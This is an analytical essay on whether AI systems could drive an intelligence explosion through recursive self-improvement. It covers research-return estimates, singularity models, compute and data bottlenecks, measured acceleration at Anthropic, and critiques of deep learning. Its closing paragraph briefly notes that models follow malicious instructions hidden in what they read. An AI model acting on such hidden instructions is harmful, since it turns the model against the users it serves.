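Tadepalli thinks the same simplification makes an explosion look too easy. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute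 has to cover more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires a return above 1 on each kind of progress, however high the return on the other.

This seems a fair criticism of an equation that includes the number of researchers but not what they can do. Accepting it makes the condition stricter, but the outcome still depends on whether a return exceeds 1. A shortage of compute for experiments could make the condition stricter still if extra AI labour is a poor substitute for running experiments.

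### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In equations like Jones's, where the speed of progress is proportional to a power of A, growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on using a power. If the speed is instead proportional to A × log A, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but A remains finite at every date. This growth is doubly exponential, meaning the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

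To tell the two kinds of growth apart, Ord divides the range from today's A to infinity into small steps. The time for each step is its size divided by the speed at which A is growing at that point. If these times add up to a finite total, the equation has a mathematical singularity. The total is finite when the speed is A² and infinite when it is A × log A.

A × log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to log A. Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But research would follow it closely only by a lucky coincidence, since a little more duplication or difficulty would upset the balance. Ord says he would have considered this form a footnote if he had not gone on to look at how long each improvement takes.

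### The time round the loop

Jones's equation assumes that a better algorithm adds to the research effort at the very moment of its discovery. In practice someone has to train, test and deploy an improved system before it can contribute, so progress comes in steps. Ord proves that, when it does, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
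2. The gains in A add up to an infinite total.

To reach infinity by a given date, A has to go round the loop infinitely many times, because each trip adds only a finite amount. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit, so even enormous gains can't produce a mathematical singularity. The trip times also have to shrink fast enough for their total to be finite. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, have an infinite total, while trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years.

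Two of Ord's examples show how little we can learn about the speed of progress from the presence of a singularity. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. This process has no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it grows to a 620-digit number after four trips, which take just over two years. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This process has a singularity after about a hundred years, but A is only about 3 after four trips. Over the next few decades, the process without the singularity is therefore the more worrying one.

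A related argument with continuous growth and a fixed delay gives the same answer. Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay between an improvement and its use removes the singularity, whatever r is. If r is above 1, growth is still roughly doubly exponential in the long run, because the logarithm of A grows by a factor of r over each delay.

Chalmers traced the speed explosion to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Adding as many artificial computer scientists as there were human ones would therefore cut the halving time to two years. His equations reached infinity in under five years if society spent heavily on the machines, and in more than twenty-one years if it spent a hundredth as much. He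 warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold.

Ord simplifies this by assuming AI does all the work from the start. Computing speed then doubles as in Chalmers's speed explosion, where the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

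Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The doublings finish at 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years, so at the date of the supposed singularity computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, speed doubles every three months, which multiplies it by 16 each year. By year 10, computers are more than 500 million times as fast as at the start. The three-month minimum keeps their speed finite, but this is still an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense if the extra speed makes for better research.

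That calculation also assumes that each cycle brings one doubling. A three-month floor on the length of each cycle limits how often AI can improve, but not how much it improves each time. Progress would still accelerate if the gains kept growing, and would slow down if they shrank.

Three months is a reasonable figure for present systems, since Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take that long or longer. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly tuning a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how far that can go. Other loops run at different speeds. Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, a better pretraining method takes months, and a change to the software around a model takes seconds. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to stop producing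 gains unless the slower ones advance too.

Ord sketches a plausible course for an explosion. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time can't shrink further, progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and it levels off when the systems approach some limit.

### A threshold that speed does not reveal

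In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev defines a reproduction number for AI improvements, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. It equals χ × a / σ, where a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction χ is how much of that benefit survives testing, security checks and everything else on the way into a successor, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If the reproduction number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

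For Jones's equation with AI labour, and with capability measured as the logarithm of A, Burtsev's reproduction number reduces to λ/β, which is r. Burtsev also accounts for losses. If the feedback is 1.5 times as strong as the hardening, but only 60% of the benefit gets through, the reproduction number is 0.9 and the process dies out. Sharing improvements can raise the number. Two companies that each have a reproduction number of 0.7 can together reach 1.2 if each also gains 0.5 from the other's improvements.

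In this model, a bigger research budget speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of an explosion, and the loop could pass the threshold while progress still looked ordinary. The length of the development cycle limits how fast improvements can build on each other. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a small lead grows at most about fivefold in a year if each cycle takes three months, and at most by half if each cycle takes a year.

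Measuring the trend more carefully would not remove the difficulty because, as Ord notes, whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on the choice of scale. Computers' chess ratings have risen roughly linearly, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A mathematical singularity, where a quantity becomes infinite in finite time, remains when we plot the quantity's logarithm instead, but it can be harmless. For example, a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes at a fixed set of tasks, which is possible without limitless intelligence.

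### Which parts depend on the technology?

None of these equations includes anything specific to neural networks. Jones was writing about economic growth, and Solomonoff and Moravec about faster computers. Ord's theorem applies to any process that improves in steps, whether each step is a new set of weights or an edit to a program's source code. But the equations are still assumptions about how research behaves. As Ord points out, measurements over a limited period can't show whether a process will reach a singularity, because its returns may change later.

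The values of λ, β and the generation time depend on how the AI works. Solomonoff thought that a machine n times as large might do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human colleagues have to put their thoughts into words. That would make λ greater than 1. Copies of one language model might do worse than a human team, since they start from the same weights and may have the same ideas.

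β depends on how many easy improvements a method has left. Burtsev expects research within a single paradigm to get harder as it approaches that paradigm's limits, until the reproduction number drops below 1. A major advance could then push the limits back and start the process again, but the β that researchers had measured for the old method would reveal little about the new one.

Generation time varies just as much. Each new language model needs a training run, each new chip design needs a factory, and each new version of a seed AI would in principle need only an edit and a test. If deep learning stalled, acceleration would still require r > 1, but forecasters would have to re-estimate r and the generation time for a method with little or no history to measure.

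## Can deep-learning systems set off an explosion by themselves?

Deep-learning systems could set off an explosion on existing chips if they improved AI software fast enough. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe this route in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts when AI can do every part of AI research, from choosing a question to training the next model. A company then runs a huge number of copies of that AI on computers it already owns. The copies find better algorithms, which let the same computers run more copies or train more capable ones. These then find further improvements.

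"Software" here means everything except the hardware: network designs, training methods, data, and the tools around a model. Eth and Davidson hold the hardware fixed to see whether the loop could continue without new chips, although in practice companies would keep buying them. A software loop is also quick. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved system for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

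### How large would the workforce be?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce from the amount of text that models generate. OpenAI alone has enough computers to produce about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error in either direction would put the number between 2 million and 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands.

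The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models. If it needed a thousand times as many tokens for a day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 20,000.

It also counts each copy as a separate person. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that copies add up like this. In the experiments he reviews, more AI agents working in parallel get through many problems faster, but their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He admits he has less data than he would like. If he is right, λ (the exponent for how much extra researchers speed up progress) is low for copies of one model, and 20 million copies would do the work of far fewer than 20 million people.

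### Estimates of r

Progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. If software efficiency doubles more often than the number of researchers does, r is above 1, and they conclude that it probably is.

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central values, which Chan and colleagues rely on, run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. All three central values are above 1, which favours an explosion, but only one interval lies entirely above 1, so the evidence is far from conclusive.

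To calculate a speed from these values, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After nine doublings, the growth rate is more than ten times its starting value. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, all nine take about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 17 months begin at full automation, and the calculation assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

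That λ looks too high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones expected duplicated work to keep λ below 1. A likely explanation is that companies were adding compute rapidly over the same years, so gains that came from chips were attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to inflate r. The timetable also depends on λ. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is only 0.6, the same method gives about three years for the tenfold speed-up.

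Other errors could move r in either direction. The existing estimates use training efficiency, but the number of copies a company can run depends on how much compute a finished model needs to run. Most estimates also leave out the gains from tuning and better tools, and including them would raise r. Counting authors misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Economists have checked the underlying equation only against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than growth during an explosion would be.

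According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a more recent estimate by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas finds that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since r can be above 1 while ideas get harder to find.

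### Would experiments run out of compute?

AI researchers need chips because they test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. If millions of automated researchers shared those chips, each would have very little compute. They could partly compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run, but nobody knows how much this would help.

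In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Their result depends on how large an experiment has to be.

Suppose researchers can judge a new algorithm from small tests of a fixed size. An improvement that halves the compute each test needs lets the same chips run twice as many tests, so better software eases the compute shortage. Now suppose instead that a test is informative only if it is at least a hundredth as large as the company's biggest training run. Better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs, but they also let the company train a more powerful model on the same chips, and the tests have to grow to keep up. The number of useful tests then stays the same however much the software improves.

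Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow in this way, the limited data suggest a software-only explosion is impossible. The evidence is mixed on whether experiments must grow like this. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. But some ideas work well in a small model and fail in a large one, or the reverse. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute to see what happens, which would be expensive. A cheap alternative would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

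Past gains in efficiency may also have depended on growing scale. Hans Gundlach and co-authors found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains only when a company trains with a lot of compute. If companies stopped adding compute, automated researchers' best ideas might no longer help.

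Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising efficiency from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing, which made those algorithms the ones worth finding. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed supply of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This seems plausible, but the explosion would then depend on a kind of progress that companies have had little reason to pursue, and the measured values of r would be a poor guide to that progress.

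### Training time, data and the tasks AI can't do

Each generation of models takes time to train, which by Ord's argument rules out infinite growth but not a very rapid rise. Anthropic's recent models suggest that generations are getting shorter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. But the training runs may have overlapped, and the dates don't show how much each model helped build the next.

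Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Other researchers think better algorithms have mainly helped by getting more out of the same data.

In mathematics and programming, companies already get around the data shortage by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares this to AlphaZero's self-play, which took only four hours to master chess. The method works where a computer can easily check the answer. It partly suits AI research, because an agent can change training code and measure whether the model improves. It suits biology much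 less, because experiments on living things are slow and expensive. According to the article, a new paradigm may be necessary before AI can learn as much as people do from few examples.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at work that a computer can check, including improving AI algorithms, while its other abilities advance slowly. The feedback loop could then run at full strength and still have little effect on most of the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but acknowledge that a narrow system might make a discovery, such as a method for learning from very little data, that would extend the gains to other abilities.

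A few tasks that AI cannot do could also end the acceleration early. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which takes half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, training would still take half as much compute as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Even where AI can help, some parts of training have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

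They also cite an experiment in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found speedups cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost more at first, about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of what other agents would do.

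### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive research has to become for each step up in AI capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a model that scores five points higher can complete tasks twice as long in tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

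Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback sustains itself if each point of capability makes research at least 15% more productive. The 15% comes from two estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so 15% more effort should eventually raise efficiency by about 15%. Models gain roughly 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has the same effect as compute, so 15% more efficiency is worth about one point. At the 15% threshold, each point therefore produces enough research to gain another, and above it, each point produces more than one.

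They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, to see how close the companies are. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%.

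The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that Claude is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, at four times the speed, and considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Kwa (2026), however, starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, provided the extra code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

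The result depends heavily on which of these figures is right. The table applies the same 16-point calculation to several of them.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the feedback must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of a METR survey of technical workers) | 2% | 7 times |
| 2-fold (high end of the same survey) | 4% | 3.4 times |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's engineers) | 9% | 1.7 times |
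| 9.4-fold | 15% | At the threshold |

In a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, Naam claims that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. The low end of METR's survey gives a shortfall in that range, while Anthropic's figure gives a much smaller one. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how much AI helps researchers today, which is an empirical question, though the evidence is poor.

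These figures are also averages over more than a year, and the feedback may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to help researchers more as models improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff put their gain from the newest internal model at twelvefold, twice what they reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research productivity doubled and the newer model scored less than five points higher, the latest gain was more than 15% per point. METR regards these staff estimates as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

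The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Noahpinion summarises, gives a more general reply to sceptics such as Naam. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is good at and offers many easy gains to a very persistent researcher, so he expects AI to get better at it just as suddenly. If he is right, today's feedback is a poor guide to next year's. But a proof is either right or wrong, while a new training method may need a long and expensive run before anyone can tell whether it works.

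### What AI does in AI research

AI already does much of the routine work. Chan and colleagues report that its share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research and development that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The company used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders can't easily check the number. Naam notes that the same data include no cases of AI completing the work fully autonomously.

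AI's judgement about research is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of decisions that come up during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by its staff's AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company probably wouldn't give the tools that much compute unless it found them useful.

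In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. That human direction matters a lot. In the company's data on its own research, which Naam analyses, models completed without human help only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The length of task they could finish alone 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and in July it was no greater than the average for the year so far.

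METR's tests give far longer times. Claude Mythos Preview completed 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours, and Naam extrapolates to about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or 16 times the figure from OpenAI's own research. He concedes that the two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is still a good reason to be careful about forecasts that use benchmark results to measure automated research. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

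AI has also attempted whole research projects, with mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of four such attempts by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who found weaknesses both in how the AI judged what was worth pursuing and in how it carried out the work. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

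### Has progress sped up?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. Two months later, an outside investigation by METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reached a different result. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, the investigators estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

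According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall range for the speed-up is wider, from 1.3 to 3. METR's investigators are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and they guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of about 1.2 without AI. People still run the research and use the models mainly as assistants, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

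Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify but says the details would show other companies how to go faster. The index also mostly covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

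Unreleased models contribute a lot to the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's own estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newer internal models.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports another objection, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection, because experiments and AI assistants use chips too. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without more compute or more people, and no company has stopped adding either.

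The pace of progress can also double when r is below 1. If AI made researchers twice as productive once and then helped no further, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again as ideas got harder to find. New techniques can speed up progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to models that reason at length before they answer. That improvement in how people build models would have sped up progress even without a feedback loop.

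METR's investigators saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but they changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and have little confidence in that conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The dispute about r is over whether it will compound, and one year's doubling can't settle that.

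The investigation was relevant to Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about that. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall progress and what it expects from future models.

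### Would these numbers apply to another paradigm?

The numbers describe deep learning, and mostly language models, so a forecaster can't assume they apply to another paradigm. Ho and Whitfill measured r from the work of people in today's AI subfields. The 15% threshold depends on how neural networks respond to training compute, and the estimate of 20 million researchers depends on how much text language models produce.

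Rates of improvement differ a lot even within deep learning. These are the times for efficiency to double that Eth and Davidson collected from several studies:

| Task | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Running image-recognition systems, 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Training image-recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
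| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |

To judge how fast a very different type of AI might improve, they suggest looking at how computer algorithms in general have improved over several decades. On problems with very large datasets, nearly half of the classes of algorithm barely improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about a quarter doubled in less than a year. If the new type of AI were like the first group, even a large number of automated researchers could improve it very little, but if it were like the last group, it could improve as fast as language models have.

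A different paradigm would also change the bottlenecks. A system that learned from a few examples, as people do, would not be limited by the supply of internet text, and one that worked well on a few chips would need less computing power for experiments. A system that had to learn by moving a robot around the physical world might be slower to improve than a language model. Chan and colleagues include new paradigms among the software advances that automated researchers might find, so a software explosion could begin with deep learning and continue with another paradigm.

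## Why do some researchers expect deep learning to stall?

A software explosion can begin with deep learning only if deep-learning systems get good enough to do AI research by themselves. Some researchers think current models will never reach AGI, so they don't expect this to happen. A separate claim is that a deep-learning system couldn't improve itself even if it did reach AGI, because neither it nor its makers can read what training has put into its weights. The two claims are independent and rest on different evidence.

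### Learning about the world from text

LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to build an alternative to language models, makes the best-known case against them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can act intelligently only if it can predict the consequences of its actions.
2. To predict them, it needs a world model, meaning an internal model of how the world works.
3. Text holds too little information about the world for a system to learn a good world model from it.
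4. A system that learns mainly from text will therefore fall short of human-level intelligence.

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun's argument for the first premise. He said that everybody in AI is now talking about agents that act in the world, but almost none of these agents can predict the results of their actions. In support of the third premise, LeCun calculates in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* that the public text on the internet comes to about 100 trillion bytes. That is roughly as much data as a child takes in through its eyes in four years, or as people upload to YouTube in half an hour.

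The calculation is weaker than it seems, because much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, while text contains conclusions that people have already worked out. Children born blind miss nearly all of this visual data and still develop normal intelligence. But they also move around, touch things and find out what happens, so LeCun could drop the calculation and keep his first two premises.

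Researchers can test whether a network learns a world model from text. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two experiments with different results. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who found this compelling evidence that language models build world models. Another team trained transformers on driving directions in New York City. The networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. So a network can develop a world model by learning to predict, but that model may be poor even when the network predicts well.

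LeCun's conclusion has varied in strength. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a 2025 interview in which he said that scaling up language models alone would not be enough, which leaves room for language models with something added. In February 2026 he called them a dead end. By June, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he allowed that better language models could be one path forward, though "kind of a slow way". He also accepts that they are getting very good at writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, which matters here because much of AI research consists of writing code.

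### Success on familiar problems

Marcus's main complaint is that language models generalise unreliably. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, starts from the older meaning of "general intelligence", which was flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. On this view, language models produce increasingly good statistical approximations of intelligent behaviour, so they can do very well on a well-known test and still fail when a situation differs from what they have seen.

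For the older meaning, the three cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is a fair standard, but it doesn't establish which machines can meet it. Legg and Hutter also co-wrote the DeepMind paper by Genewein and colleagues, which considers it possible that today's paradigm will evolve fairly smoothly into AGI. Calling a model a statistical approximation doesn't settle whether it can meet the standard, because a close enough approximation of how the world behaves would also work in new situations.

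Reliability also matters less when mistakes are easy to catch. A researcher whose ideas fail nine times out of ten is still valuable if quick experiments can show which ones work, but one who makes mistakes at the same rate during a year-long project is much less useful. So Marcus's criticism could be correct about AGI, and AI could still do much of the research that leads to better AI.

Marcus's second argument is about scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data that go into it. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he points out that these are observations about the past, like Moore's law, and he thinks the trend has already begun to fade. He is right that no law of nature keeps the trend going, but it is less clear that it is fading. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) notes that even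 Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, who helped create the present approach, have suggested that returns may be diminishing. Transformer, however, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

Anthropic's recent speed-up doesn't settle this question, because METR's investigators did not attribute it to faster growth in training compute. Progress can speed up even if Marcus is right about scaling, as long as companies find other ways to improve their models.

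### Human knowledge as a ceiling

Another objection, from the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, is that language models learn from what people have written but too little from their own experience. Dupoux and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sutton and David Silver for the conclusion that a system can't learn anything beyond current human knowledge if it never interacts with an environment. The reasoning is that new knowledge comes from trying things and seeing the results. A system that only predicts human text learns which results people have reported, but can't get new ones.

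Sutton is also known for the "bitter lesson", his observation that general methods with a lot of computing power usually beat methods that build in human ideas about how to think. Language models fit this lesson in that companies improved them largely by making them bigger, but they also depend on an enormous supply of human ideas. Silver led the work on AlphaZero and has raised over a billion dollars to build other systems that learn without imitating people.

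Genewein and colleagues describe a stronger version of the ceiling, which they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. It would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation, and it seems very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity. Today's models may likewise be able to recombine our concepts extremely quickly but unable to form new ones.

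The thought experiment is suggestive, but no individual from before Newton could have reached general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries, as well as new mathematics and measurements. A fairer comparison would give the imaginary model the same opportunities, including instruments and many successors that could learn from its work. The barrier would then look more like a limit on speed. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that if new concepts have to come from observing the world, machine intelligence may grow only as fast as experiments allow.

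Current models also do more than imitate. During reinforcement learning, they learn from their own attempts at problems, which is a limited kind of experience. But Transformer points out that most of what they know still comes from human text, and that they struggle in situations with no clear right answer. Sutton's objection therefore applies fully to a model that has only been pretrained, and partly to the models that companies release.

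The same difference matters for the shortage of human-written text. A model that repeatedly trains on its own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse, so generated data helps only if there is a reliable way to tell which answers are best. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data could slow progress without stopping it.

### Models that stop learning

A released model's weights are frozen, so it learns "essentially nothing", as Dupoux and colleagues put it. They contrast this with children, who learn all the time and switch between watching, trying things and asking. A bigger training set can't fully make up for the difference, because the real world keeps changing and always contains rare cases that the training data missed.

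People also need far less experience than deep learning systems do. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a driving licence with 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and as Transformer notes, it still sometimes drives in circles. Waymo's driving model is a neural network but not a language model, so the comparison is evidence of a weakness in deep learning generally, not just in language models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because people start with brains already shaped by evolution.

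It is less clear how much this matters for recursive self-improvement. Dupoux and colleagues complain that AI companies outsource learning to human experts, who collect the data, design the training and build a new model whenever the old one no longer fits. If AI systems took over the experts' work, each model would still stop learning on release, but AI would keep producing better successors without people. A lack of continual learning would make this process slower and more expensive. It would also make AI a worse researcher in the meantime, since a person who spends six months on a problem gets better at it, while a model can only refer back to its notes.

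### Additions or a replacement?

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe is insufficient for AGI, but most of the remedies they list would build on that recipe. They also name some problems that could require bigger changes. Models make things up, follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read, and can go wrong when they learn to act from records of what people did. These problems have all become less serious with newer models, but nobody knows whether that will continue.

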